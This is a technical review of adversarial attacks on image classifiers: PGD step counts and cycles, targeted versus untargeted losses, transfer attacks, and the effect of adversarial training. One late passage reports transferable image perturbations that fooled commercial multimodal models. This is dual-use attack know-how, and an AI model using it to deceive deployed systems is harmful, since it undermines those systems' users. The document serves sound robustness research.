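### How many steps does an attack need?

Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on 12 robust classifiers from RobustBench. Each attack started at the original image, without added noise, and used steps of a quarter of the perturbation budget, which was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They stopped an attack at the first misclassification, or when it returned to an image it had already visited. The last column of the table shows how many steps the second rule saved compared with stopping only at misclassifications.

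| Dataset | Classifier | Successful attacks, median steps (mean) | Failed attacks, median steps | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 3 (3.61) | 82 | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 3 (3.58) | 79 | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 3 (3.88) | 88 | 89.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-ConvStem | 3 (3.66) | 578 | 41.7% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 3 (3.84) | 72 | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_edm | 2 (7.96) | 1,000 | 1.7% |
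| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 3 (3.23) | 37 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 3 (2.95) | 34 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_trades | 3 (7.54) | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon2019 | 3 (4.77) | 442 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 3 (4.52) | 40 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | R18_ddpm | 3 (3.18) | 33 | 96.4% |

On every classifier, including the undefended ResNet-50, at least half of the successful attacks changed the label before any pixel reached its limit. Almost all the computation goes into images that never change label. On ConvNeXt-L, successful attacks accounted for about 0.1% of the 29 million steps that PGD needed without the second rule.

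A few images take much longer to change label, and Doldo and colleagues mention some that need thousands of steps. In their tests on the CIFAR classifiers, increasing the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 changed the label of nine more images out of 10,000 on Improving_edm, eight on Improving_trades, one on Carmon2019 and none on the other four classifiers.

Croce and Hein also found that the loss levels off after a few steps, except when the steps are extremely small. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Ten steps can still be far too few against an unusual defence. Pintor and colleagues retested a group of networks trained to differ from one another. The group's designers had reported 48% robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD, but this fell to 0% with 100 steps.

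### Why a fixed step leads to a cycle

Most of the savings in the table come from attacks that end up repeating the same few images. Two pixels are enough to show how this happens. Suppose both start at 0, the budget is 1 and the step size is 0.25. The loss has a single peak outside the box, where the first pixel is 1.5 and the second is 0.65, and it falls with distance from the peak in every direction. Each step then moves each pixel towards its value at the peak:

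| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pixel | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first pixel reaches its limit at the fourth step. Every later step pushes it past the limit, and projection brings it back. The second pixel can't settle at 0.65, because a step always moves it by 0.25. It overshoots to 0.75, returns to 0.5 and overshoots again. From the fourth step on, the image alternates between two points on the edge of the box.

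The image after six steps is the same as the image after four. Plain PGD computes each new image from the current one alone, using the gradient there, a fixed step size and the projection, so it will keep alternating between images four and five. The classifier labels both correctly, so no later step can produce an error. This proof does not cover attacks with momentum or a changing step size, because they can return to an image and then produce a different next one. It also does not cover classifiers that add randomness, because the gradient at the same image may be different the second time.

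In principle, every such run must eventually repeat itself, because with steps of a quarter of the budget, each pixel can take only nine values, from ε below its original value to ε above it. But a CIFAR-10 image then has 9 to the power of 3,072 possible versions, so this doesn't guarantee a cycle within 1,000 steps. On Improving_edm and Improving_trades, at least half of the failed attacks used all 1,000 steps, and cycle detection saved less than 2%.

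Doldo and colleagues found cycles only on the edge of the box. Cycles of four or more steps were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. On Carmon2019, one attack entered a two-step cycle after 845 steps and another entered a four-step cycle after 934. In another two-step cycle, they measured a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between the signs of successive gradients, so about 15% of the signs (roughly 460 of 3,072) reversed at every step. The pixels whose signs stayed the same must have been at their limits, because otherwise they would have kept moving.

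### What a cycle does not prove

A cycle shows that PGD will fail from that starting point with that step size, but not that the image is safe. Suppose the wrong class in the example fills a disc around the peak, and the disc meets the edge of the box only where the second pixel is between about 0.57 and 0.73. The cycle misses this range because the second pixel alternates between 0.5 and 0.75. With steps of 0.1, the attack reaches the range at the tenth step, when the second pixel is at 0.6, and succeeds.

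Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a random point whenever they detected a cycle, within a total of 500 steps. On the four CIFAR classifiers where cycles were most common, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 percentage points, or 25 to 34 images out of 10,000. So a few of the images that had ended in a cycle were vulnerable.

The Auto-PGD results from the same experiments are doubtful. On Carmon2019, Doldo and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD, which would make Auto-PGD a much weaker attack than PGD. Croce and Hein had tested the same classifier with the same loss and budget, and obtained 61.47% with Auto-PGD, using five runs of 100 steps, and 61.86% with PGD at the same step size of ε/4. The two papers' PGD results nearly match, but their Auto-PGD results differ by almost eight points, so Doldo and colleagues probably set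 up their Auto-PGD test wrongly. They report even larger gaps between the two attacks on three other classifiers, and those need an independent check before anyone relies on them. The findings about cycles do not depend on this comparison.

### Step counts as a measure of distance

Some training methods use the number of steps to the first error to estimate how close an image is to a decision boundary, and give more weight to images that are easy to attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, argue that this number is too coarse and depends too much on the path the attack takes.

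The number of steps needed to change the label is a coarse measure because it can only be a whole number. If an attack with steps of ε/4 succeeds at the third step, the boundary lies between half and three-quarters of the budget along its path. With steps of ε/10, the same path would give a count of six, seven or eight. The highest count is also ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues allowed ten steps on CIFAR-10, the images with a count of 10 included some close to a boundary as well as those that are hard to attack.

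A test on one image shows that the attack's path matters. PGD ran for up to 50 steps, but its loss almost stopped rising at the 14th step and it never succeeded, so the image received the maximum score of 50. A variant with momentum and an adjustable step size followed a very similar path at first, but its loss kept rising and it succeeded at the 15th step. The image therefore looks very safe under PGD but fairly vulnerable under the variant.

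Wang and colleagues propose using a margin between probabilities instead, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. It varies continuously, but like the margin between logits, it is only a rough guide to distance in pixels. They compute one version on the original image, which requires no attack, and another on the attacked image. They describe their measure as independent of the path, but the second version still depends on which image the attack produces.

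### Stopping early during training

Whether an attack stops at the first error or continues also affects adversarial training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that images from the later steps of an attack make poor training examples. In their two-class illustration, the last five steps of a ten-step attack move images far across the boundary, among the other class's unaltered images. The network must then learn to give different labels to examples that are mixed together. They saw the same mixing inside a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. After 20 steps of PGD, the network's seventh-layer outputs for the two classes overlapped heavily, but the overlap was much smaller when they stopped each attack at its first error.

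Their method, friendly adversarial training, continues each attack for a chosen number of steps, τ, after the first error. With τ = 0 the attack stops at that error, and with τ equal to the maximum number of steps it is ordinary PGD. As they raised τ, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at around τ = 2. On a large CIFAR-10 network, friendly training gave 89.34% accuracy on clean images and 46.13% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for standard adversarial training, figures they took from an earlier paper. They concluded that a network can become robust without losing accuracy on clean images.

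A later test with a stronger attack contradicts this. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without early stopping, using three schedules that raised τ during training:

| Test | Full PGD in training | Early-stopped PGD in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.52% | 85.67% to 86.56% |
| Ten steps of PGD | 53.58% | 52.65% to 53.22% |
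| AutoAttack | 48.51% | 45.96% to 46.60% |

Stopping the attack early during training raised accuracy on clean images by three to four points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two. The drop barely shows under ten-step PGD. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) lists several other methods that stop at the first error, and warns that stronger attacks can defeat networks tested only with PGD. Training on the late iterates therefore seems to make the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images.

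### Early iterates and transfer

For transfer attacks, the early part of a run can be more useful than the end. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, studied attacks with two phases. The first phase is an ordinary iterative attack on a substitute network. The second starts again from the original image and tries to change the outputs of one of the network's middle layers as much as possible in a chosen direction. An earlier method had taken this direction from the last iterate of the first phase. Li, Guo and Chen took it from all the iterates:

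direction = Σ L(xₜ, y) · (g(xₜ) − g(x)) / ‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖₂

Here g gives the outputs of the middle layer, x is the original image and xₜ is the perturbed image after t steps. Each perturbed image contributes the direction in which it changed the layer's outputs, weighted by its loss.

Li, Guo and Chen first tested how long the first phase should run when only its last iterate supplies the direction. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 0.03, transfer was best after about ten steps and worse after longer runs. Without a second phase, however, running the ordinary attack for longer improved transfer. A later iterate can therefore transfer better than an earlier one but supply a worse direction for the second phase. They suggest that the early iterates are less closely fitted to the substitute network. They also note that the attack converges quickly, so later iterates are very similar and add little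 information.

With the first phase fixed at ten steps, using all the iterates improved on using the last one alone. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, extended the ImageNet tests. The table gives average success rates on networks other than the substitute:

| Year and dataset | Budget | Ordinary attack | Guided by last iterate | Guided by all iterates |
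|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 43.11% | 77.49% | 79.38% |
| 2020, ImageNet | 0.03 | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| 2022, ImageNet | 8/255 | 27.46% | 60.02% | 63.38% |
| 2022, ImageNet | 16/255 | 48.35% | 87.45% | 88.57% |

Most of the gain comes from the second phase itself. Using all the iterates adds two to four points at the smaller budgets and about one at 16/255. All three people who wrote the 2020 paper also co-wrote the 2022 one, so the later paper is not an independent test.

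Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence with another method in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*. They ran a few extra steps near the original image, kept the accumulated gradients as momentum, and then began the main attack. One extra step clearly raised the success rate on other networks, and the benefit levelled off after about five. They conclude that gradients measured close to the original image transfer best. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that three attacks that accumulate gradients do not benefit from more steps, and that too many steps can make transfer worse.

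These results fit the maps by Liu and colleagues, in which different networks agreed more about the labels near the photograph than about those farther away. If early steps follow directions that many networks share, the first wrong label should carry over to another network more often than a later one. The transfer studies recorded only whether the second network made an error, so they don't test this prediction.

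## How does aiming at a chosen class change the path and the endpoint?

In an untargeted attack, every wrong class pulls on the image. A targeted attack steps down the cross-entropy loss for one chosen class, c. In a linear classifier, the direction of the step, before the sign function, is

−∇ₓL(x, c) = w(c) − Σ p(j) w(j)

The sum runs over all the classes, including c. It is an average of the classes' weights in which each class counts in proportion to its probability. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the direction also equals

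Σ p(j) (w(c) − w(j))

where the sum leaves out c. Each term helps the target gain on one rival, and the correct class is now just one of the rivals. It usually has most of the probability at the start, so the first step mainly raises the target relative to the correct class.

The coefficients p(j) in this second sum add up to 1 − p(c), while those in the untargeted gradient add up to 1 − p(y). On a confidently classified image, an untargeted attack therefore starts with a weak gradient that tends to grow as the correct class loses probability, whereas a targeted attack starts with a strong gradient that shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. When that probability reaches 0.999, the coefficients add up to only 0.001.

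### An example with two routes

Take a linear classifier with two pixels, both starting at 0, and the correct label A.

- Class A has weights (0, 0) and bias 2.
- Class B has weights (2, 0) and bias 1.
- Class C has weights (−1, 3) and bias 0.

At the start, the probabilities are about 0.67 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.09 for C. The untargeted direction is 0.24 × (2, 0) + 0.09 × (−1, 3), or about (0.40, 0.27), so both pixels go up. If the attacker aims at C, the direction is about (−1.40, 2.73), so the first pixel goes down and the second goes up. The signs stay the same throughout both attacks. In the table, t is the distance each pixel has moved.

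| t | Untargeted: logits of A, B, C | Label | 1 − p(A) | Aimed at C: logits of A, B, C | Label | 1 − p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | A | 0.33 | 2, 1, 0 | A | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 2, 1.8, 0.8 | A | 0.53 | 2, 0.2, 1.6 | A | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 2, 2.6, 1.6 | B | 0.71 | 2, −0.6, 3.2 | C | 0.24 |
| 1.2 | 2, 3.4, 2.4 | B | 0.85 | 2, −1.4, 4.8 | C | 0.06 |

The untargeted attack ends at B however large the budget is, because C's logit stays 1 below B's. The attack aimed at C goes directly from A to C, and B's logit falls throughout. Both attacks cross a boundary at t = 0.5, so C is no harder to reach than B. The untargeted attack reached B instead only because B was more probable at the start.

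Real networks also give different labels to the same starting picture when the perturbation aims at a different class. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) computed a direction that raises the score of a chosen class and lowers that of the original, then moved a picture along it until the label changed. GoogLeNet labelled their goldfish "mud turtle" when they aimed at the most similar class and "box turtle" when they aimed at the 13th most similar. When they instead followed the sign of the ordinary loss gradient, the label became "starfish".

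### Why a targeted path can cross other classes

An attack aimed at one class can still pass through others on the way. In the earlier two-pixel example, the untargeted attack went from A through B to C. An attack aimed at C raises both pixels in the same way, so it also passes through B. Every continuous path from A to C must cross B, because all three logits depend only on the sum of the two pixels.

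A third class can become the predicted label along the way if it starts with a higher logit than the target and the changes that raise the target's logit also raise its own. Classes similar to the target often benefit from the same changes. In a deep network, the slopes of the logits change along the path, so even a class that starts with a lower logit than the target can become the predicted label, as "4" did in the attack by Wei and colleagues that turned a 1 into an 8.

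With a budget of 1, the attack aimed at C in that example uses up its budget while the label is still B, which counts as a failure in a targeted test but a success in an untargeted one. A model can therefore have very low robust accuracy even when the targeted success rate is low.

### The least likely class

Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the class with the lowest probability because they found many untargeted errors on ImageNet uninteresting. ImageNet has a thousand classes, some very similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so aiming at it might change the label from a dog to an airplane.

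Kurakin and colleagues' second paper reports top-1 accuracy and top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five most probable. Subtracting top-1 from top-5 accuracy gives the share of images whose correct label ranks second to fifth. With a budget of 2 levels, this share was 26.0% after the least-likely-class attack and 11.7% after the untargeted attack. With 16 levels, the shares were 3.7% and 2.9%. At small budgets, the least-likely-class attack more often left the correct class in second to fifth place, as expected of an attack that raises one class instead of concentrating on lowering the correct one.

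### How much harder are some targets than others?

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label. They minimised the squared length of the change plus a constant times this margin loss:

f(x′) = max( max z(i) − z(c), −κ )

The inner maximum runs over all classes except the target c. If the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the target "frog", the loss is 5 − 0 = 5. It reaches zero when the "frog" logit equals the highest of the other logits. κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the loss stops falling. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main tests, which leaves the target only just ahead. A higher κ gives a wrong label with higher confidence.

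The margin loss pushes at full strength until the target class leads by the required margin, whereas the size of the cross-entropy gradient varies greatly during the attack. For random targets on MNIST, the cross-entropy version needed perturbations about 25% larger than the margin version did.

To compare targets, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they tried every wrong class and recorded the easiest, the hardest and a random one. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

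| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |

The CIFAR-10 ratio is somewhat inflated because the network already mislabelled about 20% of images, and those need no change in the easiest case. For ImageNet, the published columns are headed "untargeted" and "least likely", although Carlini and Wagner say they approximated the easiest and hardest cases with 100 random classes. Either way, the choice of target matters most on the dataset with the most classes.

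Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image for every kind of target. A single gradient step did not, even with the budget that worked best. On ImageNet, one step could always produce some wrong label, but it reached a random target on 2% of images and the least likely class on none. The iterative version reached these targets on 99% and 98% of images. A bigger step in the original direction rarely leads to a distant class, so the attacker has to adjust the direction along the way.

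Carlini and Wagner followed a straight line from each original image to its attacked version and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability can stay near zero for much of the way and then climb steeply. This makes the probability a poor measure of progress.

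### Trying several targets in turn

Targeted attacks are also useful to testers who don't care which wrong label they get. An untargeted attack can use its whole budget moving towards a class it can't reach when it could have reached another, as in the earlier example where it moved towards "dog" although "frog" was nearer.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem using an example with one pixel and three classes. Raising the pixel's value brings the first wrong class's score closer to the correct class's, but the allowed perturbation is too small to close the gap. Lowering the value can make the second wrong class score highest. PGD with the untargeted margin loss moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher at its random starting point. It raises the pixel's value and fails from half of the starting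 points, so two runs have only a 75% chance of at least one success.

Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted, gives each run a different target c and maximises z(c) − z(y). In a linear classifier this difference is linear, so any local maximum within the budget is also the global maximum, and PGD can reach it from any start. One run for each wrong class therefore always finds an error if one exists. The team also tested a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Where an error was possible, two untargeted runs found one 96.16% of the time. The two runs always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was.

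The guarantee does not extend to deep networks in general, so Gowal and colleagues compared the methods by experiment. They gave a carefully tuned PGD and MultiTargeted the same amount of computation, 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,800 on MNIST:

| Adversarially trained network | Robust accuracy, tuned PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
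| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted found errors on 46 and 63 more images out of 10,000. On MNIST it did slightly worse. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network was far from linear around the test images, and concluded that using many random starts matters more there than the choice of loss. A smaller, more nearly linear MNIST network suited MultiTargeted better.

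The choice of attack can also change which defence looks best. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise. That network looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted. They suggest that the extra layers make more classes unreachable from each image, so an untargeted attack is more likely to pursue a class it can't reach.

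AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, applies the same idea with nine targets per image. For each target c, its version of PGD maximises

(z(c) − z(y)) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Because of the division, multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. On ImageNet they leave out 990, though MALT's different choice of nine made little difference.

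Both methods compare the target only with the correct class. Once z(c) exceeds z(y), the image is misclassified, but a third class may have a higher logit than either. A successful run can therefore end with a label other than the target.

### Reaching the target on a second network

Aiming matters most in transfer attacks, where a network that the attack wasn't run on has to give the image the chosen label. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) ran 20 steps on a group of five ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. On average, a standard attack that randomly resized the image between steps reached the target on 81.2% of images for the group, but on only 29.1% for a sixth network outside it.

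Li and colleagues blame the fading gradient for part of this gap. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so fading alone does no harm unless rounding errors distort the gradient. They argue that momentum makes the fading harmful, because it rescales the gradients so that even a very faint one from late in the attack counts as much as an early one. Successive perturbations then become nearly identical, and the attack stops adapting its direction. Their loss, whose gradient grows as the image nears the target, raised success on the sixth network to 35.9%. Adding a term that pushes the image away from its original class raised it to 38.0%.

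Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found a simpler remedy. They dropped softmax and minimised −z(c), the target's logit with its sign reversed. The slope of this logit loss with respect to z(c) is always −1, compared with −(1 − p(c)) for cross-entropy. They also ran the attack for much longer. These are the shares of 1,000 images, computed on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 levels, that reached their targets on other networks:

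| Steps | DenseNet-121: cross-entropy | DenseNet-121: logit loss | VGG-16: cross-entropy | VGG-16: logit loss | Inception v3: cross-entropy | Inception v3: logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9% | 29.3% | 17.3% | 24.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 63.3% | 27.3% | 55.7% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 300 | 42.6% | 72.5% | 30.4% | 62.7% | 4.1% | 9.4% |

At 20 steps, the two losses are fairly close. By 300, the logit loss is far ahead on the first two networks, but almost nothing transfers to Inception v3 with either loss. Short tests can also rank methods wrongly. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the loss from Li and colleagues led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

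Zhao and colleagues credit the logit loss's constant gradient. But their attacks also used sign steps and rescaled momentum, so the difference in gradient direction between the two losses probably matters more than the difference in size. In a linear classifier, the cross-entropy step follows w(c) minus an average of the rivals' weights, while the logit loss follows w(c) alone. Suppose a pixel's weight is 0.1 for the target and 0.5 for the only serious rival. Cross-entropy lowers the pixel's value because raising it would increase the rival's score more than the target's, whereas the logit loss raises it.

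Measurements in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) fit this account. With cross-entropy, the target's logit and its lead over the other classes rose quickly in the first few steps. With the logit loss, both kept rising, but the logits of other wrong classes also rose considerably. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that rescaling the logits before computing the loss succeeds more often than using the plain logit loss.

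Low-ranked targets remain harder to transfer. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank among the source network's predictions for the original image:

| Original rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy works better when the target is the runner-up class, but its success rate falls much faster as the target's rank drops. Someone who tested only the easiest target would therefore choose the wrong loss for lower-ranked ones.

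Zhao and colleagues also removed the budget and started from random noise, and the resulting perturbations showed recognisable features of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that many networks learn and that people can see, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing features that mean nothing to people. This could explain why targeted transfer keeps improving for hundreds of steps, while untargeted transfer needs only a few.

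### When the original label comes back

An image that one network classifies as the target class can still get its correct label on another. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, perturbed a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, toward the class "church". The attack lowered the probability of "bulbul" from 0.96 to zero on the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients, but on Inception v3 that probability was still 0.87.

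Zeng and colleagues therefore maximise z(c) − 0.2 z(y), which combines the targeted attack with a weaker untargeted one. After three-quarters of the steps, they also push down the ten other labels with the highest confidence. These labels often resemble the target. For example, an attack aimed at "bulbul" also raises "jay" and "jacamar", two other birds. Pushing these labels down directly could lower the target too, so they keep only the part of this push that is perpendicular to the main gradient.

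For images computed on a ResNet-50 in 200 steps and tested on a DenseNet-121, this raised the success rate from 70.0% with the logit loss to 74.9%. The average rose from 65.0% to 67.9% when images were computed on several networks and tested on one left out. These gains are modest compared with the gain from replacing cross-entropy.

In one result, the least likely class was easier to reach than a random target, the reverse of the usual order. When adversarial images were computed on Inception v3 with the logit loss and tested on DenseNet-121, 5.5% reached the least likely class and 3.6% reached a random target. Zeng and colleagues found that the original label returned less often when they aimed at the least likely class. A target far from the original class may be harder to reach on the first network but make the image less likely to return to its original label on the second.

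Transferred attacks still remove the correct label much more easily than they produce a chosen one. Zhao and colleagues submitted 100 targeted images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels. The correct label disappeared from the list for 51 images with either the logit loss or cross-entropy, but the target appeared for only 18 with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy.

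Long runs have since become standard for targeted transfer. The 2026 benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) extends the approach to six commercial models that process pictures and text, including GPT-5.4. Each attack aims a source picture at a target picture instead of a class. Average success rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, with gains on all six models. It was 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. With 100 picture pairs per model, the small differences after step 300 could be chance, so the results suggest a plateau more than a decline.

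## How does the way a classifier was trained change the path?

An attack follows the gradients of the logits, which depend on how the classifier was trained. It can therefore move the same image along very different paths for two networks with identical layers if one was trained only on clean images and the other on attacked ones.

### Three networks under the same attack

Durgule trained three copies of one small network on Fashion-MNIST. The first trained only on clean images. The other two gave equal weight to clean images and to images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for the other (pixel values run from 0 to 1). He then attacked all 10,000 test images from three random starts each:

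| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Attacked images, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Attacked images, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The second network withstands the budget it trained with, but almost nothing at twice that budget.

Durgule recorded 3,000 paths on each network at a budget of 0.1. On the ordinary network, most images lost their label at the first step, which moves each pixel by only a quarter of the budget. On the network trained at 0.1, some images lost their label early and others kept it for many steps. On the network trained at 0.2, many images kept their label through all 20 steps.

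Durgule plots these results without percentages, but the table allows an estimate. Of the images that the two adversarially trained networks classified correctly when clean, about 85% and 89% were still classified correctly in all three runs at a budget of 0.1. Most paths on both networks therefore probably keep a single label throughout. On the ordinary network, 19 steps usually remain after the first error, so a second wrong label has many more chances to appear.

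Large robust classifiers also keep most of their correct labels under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 4/255. These classifiers therefore still correctly label 59% to 78% of the images they get right without an attack. Many of the failed runs on such classifiers end in the cycles described earlier.

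### Do loss curves hide differences in robustness?

Durgule argues that the loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness. His two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies differed by about 60 percentage points.

The comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the published curves at 0.1, where the robust accuracies are 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect the curves to be similar. The gap of 60 points appears only at 0.2. He also recorded paths at that budget but did not publish their curves. The weaker network's curve must look different there. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. If about 90% of the images are misclassified, the average loss is at least 0.6.

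The same objection applies to his conclusion that the number of steps to the first error separates the networks better than the loss does. That plot also uses a budget of 0.1, so it can't show a gap that exists only at 0.2, though it can show that the few vulnerable images fail at different times on the two networks.

Durgule's evidence on gradients is stronger, because the two networks' gradients do differ at 0.1. The gradient turns much more at the first step on the network trained at 0.2 (an average cosine similarity of 0.198) than on the one trained at 0.1 (0.758). On the ordinary network, the similarity started at a moderate level and fell. A path that turns sharply is therefore not a sign of a weak classifier. Durgule suggests that training at the larger budget flattens the loss around each image, so the attack's direction varies for a few steps before it settles. These results all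 come from one small network design and one dataset.

### Why the changes become visible

The perturbation usually looks like noise on an ordinary network but tends to look like part of another object on an adversarially trained one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain the difference with a small mathematical model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

Each example in the model has a label y (+1 or −1), one strong feature and many weak features. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary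 way therefore relies on the weak features.

An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and a classifier that averages these features is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training leads instead to a classifier that uses only the strong feature. This classifier is right 95% of the time, and an attacker can change its answer only by changing the strong feature, which takes a budget of at least 1. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy in this setting has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

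In a photograph, the strong features would be things like edges, stripes and shapes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that the weak ones are also real patterns, which people don't notice but which help a network label new images. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of real networks and found that they followed the edges of objects in adversarially trained networks but looked like noise in ordinary ones. Long PGD runs on the adversarially trained networks produced pictures that could pass for members of another class, while the same attack on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original.

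The budgets for these pictures were mostly far larger than those used in training. On a version of ImageNet that groups animals into a few broad classes, the Euclidean budget was 1 in training and 40 for the pictures. On CIFAR-10, the budgets were 0.314 and 4.7, respectively. At the training budget, the same features would presumably be too faint to see.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used targeted PGD on robust classifiers to edit images, turning horses into zebras and apples into oranges. The features the attack adds depend on what the classifier has learned, which isn't always the object itself. One classifier, trained with a max-norm budget to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and the attempt to turn zebras into horses went wrong.

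If each step on a robust classifier adds features of some class, an intermediate label should usually be a class that the image has begun to resemble. A path from "cat" to "dog" might pass through another furry animal, but is unlikely to pass through "truck". Ordinary networks also tend to confuse similar classes, so robust classifiers would differ only in degree. Tsipras and colleagues published smooth sequences from one class to another, but these can't be used to test this idea because they are blends of the first and last images rather than the iterates in between.

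### Steep directions that carry no information

Training can also make a classifier sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the image. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. In their main experiment, one pixel in 25 came from the original image. A ResNet-18 trained on these enlarged images, without adversarial training, reached 95.63% clean accuracy, compared with 90.47% on the originals. The filler pixels never varied in training, so nothing limited how steeply the loss could rise when an attacker changed them.

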